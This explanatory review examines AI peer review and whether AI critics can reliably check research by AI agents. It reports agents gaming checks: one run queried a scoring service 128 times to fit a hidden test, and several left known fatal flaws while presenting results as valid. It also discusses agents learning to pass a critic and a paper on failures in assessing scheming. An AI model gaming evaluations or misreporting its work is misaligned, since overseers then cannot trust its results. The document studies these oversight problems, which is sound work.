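One option King and Worthington discuss is for a journal to publish an official prompt for AI review. Authors would run it on their draft, revise, and submit the final AI review with a letter about any remaining disagreements. In Turner's description of the scheme, the editor would also get a second AI review from a private prompt, since authors can tailor a paper to a public one. The editor would ask people to help with hard cases. Turner would let AI take over the part of reviewing that improves papers, but thinks an accountable person should decide what to publish.

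King and Worthington did not measure whether authors who followed the AI reviews produced better papers. The case for replacing human reviewers depends on that improvement. Reviews that editors prefer are plausibly more useful too, but even a thorough, courteous and accurate review can omit the one flaw that invalidates a paper's conclusion.

### The case for keeping both

Kim and colleagues favour adding AI reviewers to human ones because the two find different problems. Replacing one of three human reviewers with an AI hardly reduces the variety of criticisms, since an AI and a human overlap only slightly more than two humans do. Replacing all three with AIs reduces it a lot. The students' projects suggest that the lost criticisms would be doubts about the interpretation and about whether the conclusions follow. Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer* likewise describes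 AI as strongest at finding inconsistencies that anyone can check and weaker at judging whether research is new or important.

Similarity among reviewers also matters beyond a single paper. One reviewer's blind spot affects a few papers, but if every journal uses the same two or three models, the same kind of error gets through everywhere, and authors learn to write for those models. King and Worthington acknowledge that they did not study such collective effects.

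Kim and colleagues found that 92% of the top-rated human reviewer's criticisms were correct, although other reviewers had not raised most of them. This suggests that, at least for the best reviewers, a criticism that only one person raises is more likely to be a rare insight than a personal preference. Supporters of replacing human reviewers with AI can still argue that some of the variety in human reviews is noise. The lowest-rated human's criticisms were correct 79% of the time, slightly less often than those of any of the three models, so an editor who can find only reviewers of that quality loses less by using AI.

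AI can also help people write better reviews. For ICLR 2025, researchers randomly chose which reviews would get private feedback from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 3.5. The agent pointed out vague comments, possible misunderstandings and unprofessional remarks, and reviewers could ignore it. Of the reviewers who received feedback, 27% updated their review, about 17 percentage points more than among those who received none. Independent evaluators preferred the updated reviews. The feedback did not significantly affect which papers the conference accepted.

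## Whether critics can be relied on to check AI research

Research agents produce more work than people can read closely, and a common proposal is to have other models check it. This would work well if four things were true:

1. Finding a flaw is easier than avoiding it.
2. The critic does not share the author agent's blind spots.
3. Someone uses the criticism well.
4. The critic keeps working when agents try to satisfy it.

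All four are true to some extent. How much anyone can rely on a critic depends on how true each one is of the research being reviewed.

### Finding a flaw is easier than avoiding it

A critic has to find only one mistake among the dozens of choices an author agent has to get right. Saunders and colleagues compare this with problems in computer science whose solutions are easier to check than to find. One of their test tasks was 3-SAT, in which a model must set each variable to true or false so that every condition on a list holds. Finding a solution can take a lot of searching, but one violated condition proves an answer wrong. Some flaws in experiments are also easier to detect than to avoid. Keeping test questions out of the training data takes care at every step, but one question that appears in both sets proves leakage.

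No single observation proves that an experiment is sound, so a critic that flags nothing may only have looked in the wrong places. A missing control is also harder to identify than a violated condition, because the critic has to think of the control first.

Saunders and colleagues distinguished three abilities: generating an answer, judging whether an answer is flawed, and explaining the flaw. To compare them, they had a model write two summaries of the same text and measured the quality of the summary that each method selected:

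- Generating: take either summary at random, which gives the baseline.
- Judging: keep the summary that the model rates as less likely to be flawed.
- Explaining: have the model criticise both summaries and a person rate how valid and severe the criticisms are, then keep the summary with the less serious one.

Judging and explaining both beat the baseline, so the models could find flaws in their own work that they had failed to avoid. But judging worked better than explaining, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. The models apparently detected some problems that they couldn't or didn't put into words. Saunders and colleagues also suggest that a model may instead have recognised a writing style that tends to go with poor answers, without noticing any particular flaw. Among the artificial tasks, judging also beat explaining on 3-SAT, but explaining beat judging on six-digit addition,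 where the model only had to name a wrong digit.

Later work has found the opposite gap, in which models explain a flaw and then carry on as if it weren't there. This happened often in *Tampered ML*, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* found something similar in self-reviews. Eight combinations of model and agent software each attempted 100 research tasks, mostly based on recent papers. In 82.5% of the 800 runs, the agent identified a severe flaw in its own work and left it in place. In 63%, its review missed a fatal flaw. (One run can contain both failures.)

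These counts come from a Claude Opus 5 judge agent that read each run's report, code and logs. On 50 runs labelled by experts, it found 81% of the kinds of failure the experts had found, and 85% of the kinds it reported matched theirs. The experts also used these runs to refine the categories, so the judge may be less accurate on the other runs.

Critics can also find flaws that people have overlooked. McAleese and colleagues ran CriticGPT on ChatGPT answers that one person had already rated flawless. When it reported a problem, someone re-rated the answer using the critique, and in 24% of these cases they lowered the rating substantially because of the problem. When a second person rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% received a similarly low rating. CriticGPT probably picked out worse answers and helped people see what was wrong with them, though its critiques may also have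 led some people to rate answers lower than they deserved.

### The critic does not share the author agent's blind spots

Suppose two critics each miss 30% of flaws. If their misses are independent, both critics miss 0.3 × 0.3, or 9%. If they always miss the same flaws, both miss 30%, and the second critic adds nothing. In general, the share that both miss is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

where p₁ and p₂ are the two miss rates and ρ is the correlation between the misses. For two critics that each miss 30%, this comes to 0.09 + 0.21ρ.

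| Correlation between misses | Flaws that both critics miss | Share of the first critic's misses that the second catches |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9% | 70% |
| 0.26 | 14.5% | 52% |
| 0.36 | 16.6% | 45% |
| 0.6 | 21.6% | 28% |
| 1 | 30% | 0% |

Critics that specialise in different kinds of flaw can have a negative correlation and do better than 9%.

In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested 15 open models on short statements and counted how often both models in a pair accepted the same false one. They determined each model's verdict with a probe, a simple classifier that reads the model's internal activity. With one type of probe, the correlation between errors was 0.36 for models from the same family and 0.26 for models from different families, but the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different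 families, at 8.9% compared with 9.8%. With another type of probe, the correlation was also lower for different families, but the share was higher, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The formula shows why using a critic from a different model family may help so little. With a correlation of 0.36, reducing both critics' miss rates from 30% to 25% would cut the rate at which both miss a flaw from 16.6% to 13%. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 without improving either critic would cut it only to 14.5%. Coming from another company is therefore not a good enough reason to choose a much weaker critic. These correlations may not carry over to research, since judging a short statement is far simpler than reviewing an experiment.

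Stronger models tend to make more similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% if they had chosen among the wrong answers at random. The more accurate the models, the more often their errors matched, even when the models came from different companies. Mistakes in the answer key could explain part of this, because two good models that agreed on the right answer would both be marked wrong. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) found the same trend with a different measure of similarity.

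Different types of AI judges may still make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models, another kind of AI judge, and reports that the language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even at high effort settings. AI reviewers of scientific papers also repeat one another's criticisms far more often than human reviewers do.

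A critic can seem to favour another model's work because the two make the same errors. When Kim and colleagues used one model's answers to mark those of other models, this judge overrated models less accurate than itself, especially those from the same company, because it marked wrong answers as correct whenever they matched its own. A critic would likewise tend to approve a poor baseline that it would have chosen itself. Shared errors may also partly explain why other researchers have found that models prefer their own output. The judge also underrated models more accurate than itself, so if author agents improve faster than their critic, the critic may reject correct work more often.

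Blind spots should overlap most when an agent reviews its own work. In the AutoResearch run where the agent's self-review praised a faulty power calculation, the judge agent caught the error. The judge ran on a different company's model, but it was also told to look for failures and could inspect the code, so the different model may not be the reason. When self-reviews erred, they were almost always too lenient. In 800 runs, the judge found only three cases, all borderline, of an agent inventing a flaw in its own work, whereas separate critics often raise false alarms.

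Gorbett and colleagues also describe a way to find some shared errors without an answer key. Each critic separately judges a statement and its exact opposite, for example that the standard method received fewer tuning runs than the new one, and that it received at least as many. If both critics accept both statements, they share an error, whichever statement is true. The test can't detect a shared error when both critics accept the false statement and reject the true one. Gorbett and colleagues found that many of the errors models share are of this kind.

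### Someone uses the criticism well

Early experiments with people were encouraging. Saunders and colleagues asked people to find flaws in summaries that others had written to be misleading. People found the intended flaw 45% of the time with a model's critiques and 27% of the time without them. The writers of the summaries judged 71% of the assisted criticisms valid and 73% of the unassisted ones, so people weren't simply accepting whatever the model suggested.

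McAleese and colleagues gave contractors CriticGPT's critique of a piece of code as a first draft for their own review. The contractors often deleted its comments and occasionally added some. The resulting reviews were more thorough than those people wrote alone. They were not more thorough than CriticGPT's own, but they contained fewer nitpicks and invented bugs, so people helped mainly by removing bad comments. Contractors spent around fifty minutes on each example, even though the code was usually short. An automated research run can produce a couple of hundred submissions, and nobody could give that much attention to every claim in them.

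Having agents act on the criticism would save this time, but agents don't always use criticism well. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each tried to answer the research question of an unpublished paper. Each had six days and $3,000 for model calls, and the unpublished paper's authors graded the result. Each agent could request reviews from three outside tools and from a subagent that saw only the agent's finished paper.

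In fifteen rounds of revision, the subagent never recommended acceptance. The Stanford Agentic Reviewer, an outside tool, recommended accepting early drafts. Both agents gave this lenient review too much weight and cited it in their final reports. The agents mostly responded to fundamental objections by narrowing their claims and adding caveats, although both had used less than half of their budget for model calls. The human experts rejected both papers, and one described the writing as "dense and heavily hedged".

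The reviews were of some use. After one draft scored 3 out of 10, the agent ran stronger experiments that the reviewer had asked for. It later compared its method with a rival that had the same training budget, and the result overturned the paper's main claim. A second setup, with GPT-5.6 Sol and different agent software, reproduced nearly all the failures on one of the questions. The study covered only two questions, and both led to bad papers, so it can't show whether the AI reviewers recognise good work.

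An agent can also ignore problems it finds in its own work. In one AutoResearch run, an agent claimed that a simple model predicted heating and cooling demand 22.4% better than a neural network. In its self-review, the agent noted that the network was almost certainly broken and called the finding "uninterpretable". Retraining the network or adding a basic comparison would have taken almost no effort, but the agent did neither, and the abstract still opened with the 22.4% figure.

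Fujimura reports better results from five runs that used criticism at two stages. Before the main experiment, a critic running on GPT-6-Astra commented on the agent's five best candidate questions. It made 21 to 26 points per run, and the agent adopted 89 of the 119 at least partly. In every run, the criticism changed the agent's measurement method or what it compared. In a study of crop diversity, for example, the agent switched from a computer-classified map to farmers' own declarations, because using the same map to calibrate and test the estimates would have hidden the map's errors. The criticism never changed which question the agent chose, but the instructions didn't allow the agent to use the critic's rankings to make that choice.

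A separate reviewer made 40 findings on the finished drafts, of which the agents adopted 29 fully and 11 partly. The most serious concerned a study of whether satellite data helped match similar wetlands. In the agent's planned control tests, scrambled data changed the result about as much as the real data did, but the draft's abstract still presented the improvement. After the review, the agent wrote that it had not established an improvement due to the satellite data. Two other AI models later judged the five final papers to be at or near workshop level. But Fujimura did not compare the papers' quality before and after the criticism, so it's unclear how much they improved overall.

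Timing may explain some of the difference between these results. Fujimura's critic could influence the design before the agent had spent hours on it, while the other reviewer saw a finished draft, when the agent had two hours left to respond. Fujimura's instructions also required the agent to record whether it adopted each of the critic's points, and why. But the tasks and models differed too, so it is unclear which of these differences mattered.

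A stricter option is to block a report until the agent has changed either the experiment or the claim. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* suggests this for flaws that the agent itself has written down, but does not test it. This would make a critic harder to ignore, but it would also give agents more reason to get rid of objections without fixing the flaws.

### The critic keeps working when agents try to satisfy it

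The critic in the earlier example catches 70% of flawed experiments and flags 20% of sound ones. If 30 of 100 experiments are flawed, 14% of those it passes are flawed. But agents might reword and resubmit whatever it flags, up to five attempts in total, without fixing anything. If the critic's verdicts on each attempt are independent, a flawed experiment passes at least once with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. About 25 flawed experiments and all 70 sound ones then get through, so the flawed share is 26%, close to the 30% before any checking.

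Resubmitting the work unchanged would usually help an agent less than this, because a critic that detects a flaw once is likely to detect it again. But an agent can also learn what the critic tends to accept, and its chances of passing then improve with practice.

Training can have the same effect on a larger scale. If developers reward an author agent for passing a critic, a sound experiment gets no more reward than one whose flaw the critic misses. Where the flawed experiment is easier to produce, training favours it. The flaws that remain are then increasingly ones the critic misses, so a detection rate measured on ordinary papers overstates how many it will catch. Saunders and colleagues had the same worry about human evaluators. They also don't know whether larger models would still be better at criticising their own answers if reinforcement learning trained both the answers and the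 critiques.

There is some evidence of agents optimising against a check. In one AutoResearch run, an agent queried the scoring service 128 times and kept the settings that scored best on the hidden test. The judge found only one borderline case of an agent gaming a review, but the agents never saw the judge's criteria, so they had little opportunity. In the two case studies, the agents did know the review criteria, and the researchers found no significant cheating in the logs. The agents gave up attractive claims in favour of negative results. This is reassuring about those agents but is little evidence about agents trained to pass a particular critic. News reports in 2025 also described human authors trying to manipulate AI reviewers into giving favourable verdicts.

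Using a critic's feedback therefore makes its final approval less informative. One remedy is to use one critic for revisions and another for the final check, and never train on the second critic's verdicts. This works only if the two critics miss sufficiently different kinds of flaws. Developers would also have to keep retesting the final critic with new planted errors, because the flaws it faces will change as author agents improve.

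### Undetected errors in alignment research

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) applies these concerns to research on whether AI systems are safe. It considers a plan in which agents run safety experiments on the next generation of AI, which then helps check its own successor. The aim is an overall safety assessment that estimates the probability that the new model is not scheming (covertly pursuing a hidden objective). The paper argues that this assessment could be disastrously wrong even if no agent tries to sabotage the research.

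The first difficulty is that researchers can't safely put a powerful model in a position to cause serious harm and see what it does. They have to rely on indirect evidence, such as honesty tests or experiments on weaker models, and judge what it implies about the more powerful one. There are no clear criteria for making this judgement, and humans may be systematically wrong about it. Agents that learn from human feedback would pick up the same mistakes.

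Human researchers make such errors too, but the paper gives five reasons why those in AI research would be harder to detect:

- Training for human approval removes the errors that reviewers notice and leaves those they miss.
- Agents make mistakes that people wouldn't expect. For example, an agent might give a test file a name that reveals to the model under test that it is a test for scheming.
- Agents with the same training share assumptions, so they tend to be wrong together.
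- Agents can produce far more research than people have time to check.
- Arguments about very advanced AI may use concepts that people can't follow.

Combining the evidence can introduce another error. Suppose a safety assessment rests on ten studies, each with a 10% chance of being wrong, and fails only if all ten are wrong. If the studies are independent, the chance of failure is one in ten billion. If they all depend on one assumption that has a 10% chance of being false, the chance of failure is 10%. A critic that reviewed the studies one at a time could assess each correctly and still miss the shared assumption.

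In most fields, later experiments eventually expose flawed methods and overstated conclusions. With a powerful AI system, an overly optimistic assessment could lead to deployment before anyone finds the error, and the damage could be irreversible.

The paper considers two ways to train agents for this kind of judgement. Developers could train them on easier tasks and hope the skill carries over to hard ones, but confirming that it has would require a way to evaluate the hard tasks. They could also break a hard question into smaller ones that people can judge, for instance through a debate between two models. But some of the smaller questions would still be hard to judge, and current methods don't properly combine answers whose errors are correlated.

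The argument is mainly theoretical and includes no estimate of how often such errors would occur. The experiments on shared mistakes support part of it. Its claim about unexpected mistakes is a less certain objection to AI critics, because an error that looks strange to a person might be easy for another model to detect. The argument is much weaker for flaws that leave clear evidence, such as leaked test data, than for judgements about what a safety test implies.

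One of the paper's proposals is a test of critics in which one team would have an agent hide errors in a body of research and another team would try to find them with help from AI. Unlike most tests with planted errors, this would measure how well errors are detected when someone is trying to hide them.

### Critics as one layer among several

An unreliable critic can still be useful alongside a different kind of check. Suppose a critic misses 30% of flaws, and a second check misses half of them, independently of the critic. Together they miss 15%, whereas two critics that each miss 30%, with a correlation of 0.36 between their misses, together miss 16.6%. A mediocre check can therefore add as much as another good critic if it fails for different reasons. The second check could be a replication on new data, a benchmark chosen in advance or a review by a specialist.

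*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) shows how much benchmarks can contribute to checking AI research. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed fixes for misbehaviour in models, and benchmarks specified beforehand determined whether a fix worked, so the result doesn't depend on a critic's opinion. The agents' best methods could outperform ideas from 28 human researchers, who averaged 2.5 years' experience in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The agents had an advantage because they could keep improving their methods against the benchmarks, while the people each submitted an idea once. A critic would still be useful for checking whether the benchmarks measure the right thing and whether the agents have merely learned to score well on them.

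The paper contrasts this setting with hard-to-supervise research, where flawed human judgement could let errors through. Benchmarks can't replace that judgement, so the layers are likely to be weakest where *Automated alignment is harder than you think* predicts the most dangerous errors.

Layers of review can also weaken one another. A specialist who knows that a critic has passed an experiment may read it less carefully, so the two checks are no longer independent. One safeguard is to have people examine a random sample of the work the critic passed, without telling them that it passed. In the example of 100 experiments, the critic passes 65 on the first attempt, including 9 flawed ones. A random sample of 10 of those 65 has about an 80% chance of including at least one flawed experiment. If the reviewers recognise the flaw, they learn something about what the critic misses.
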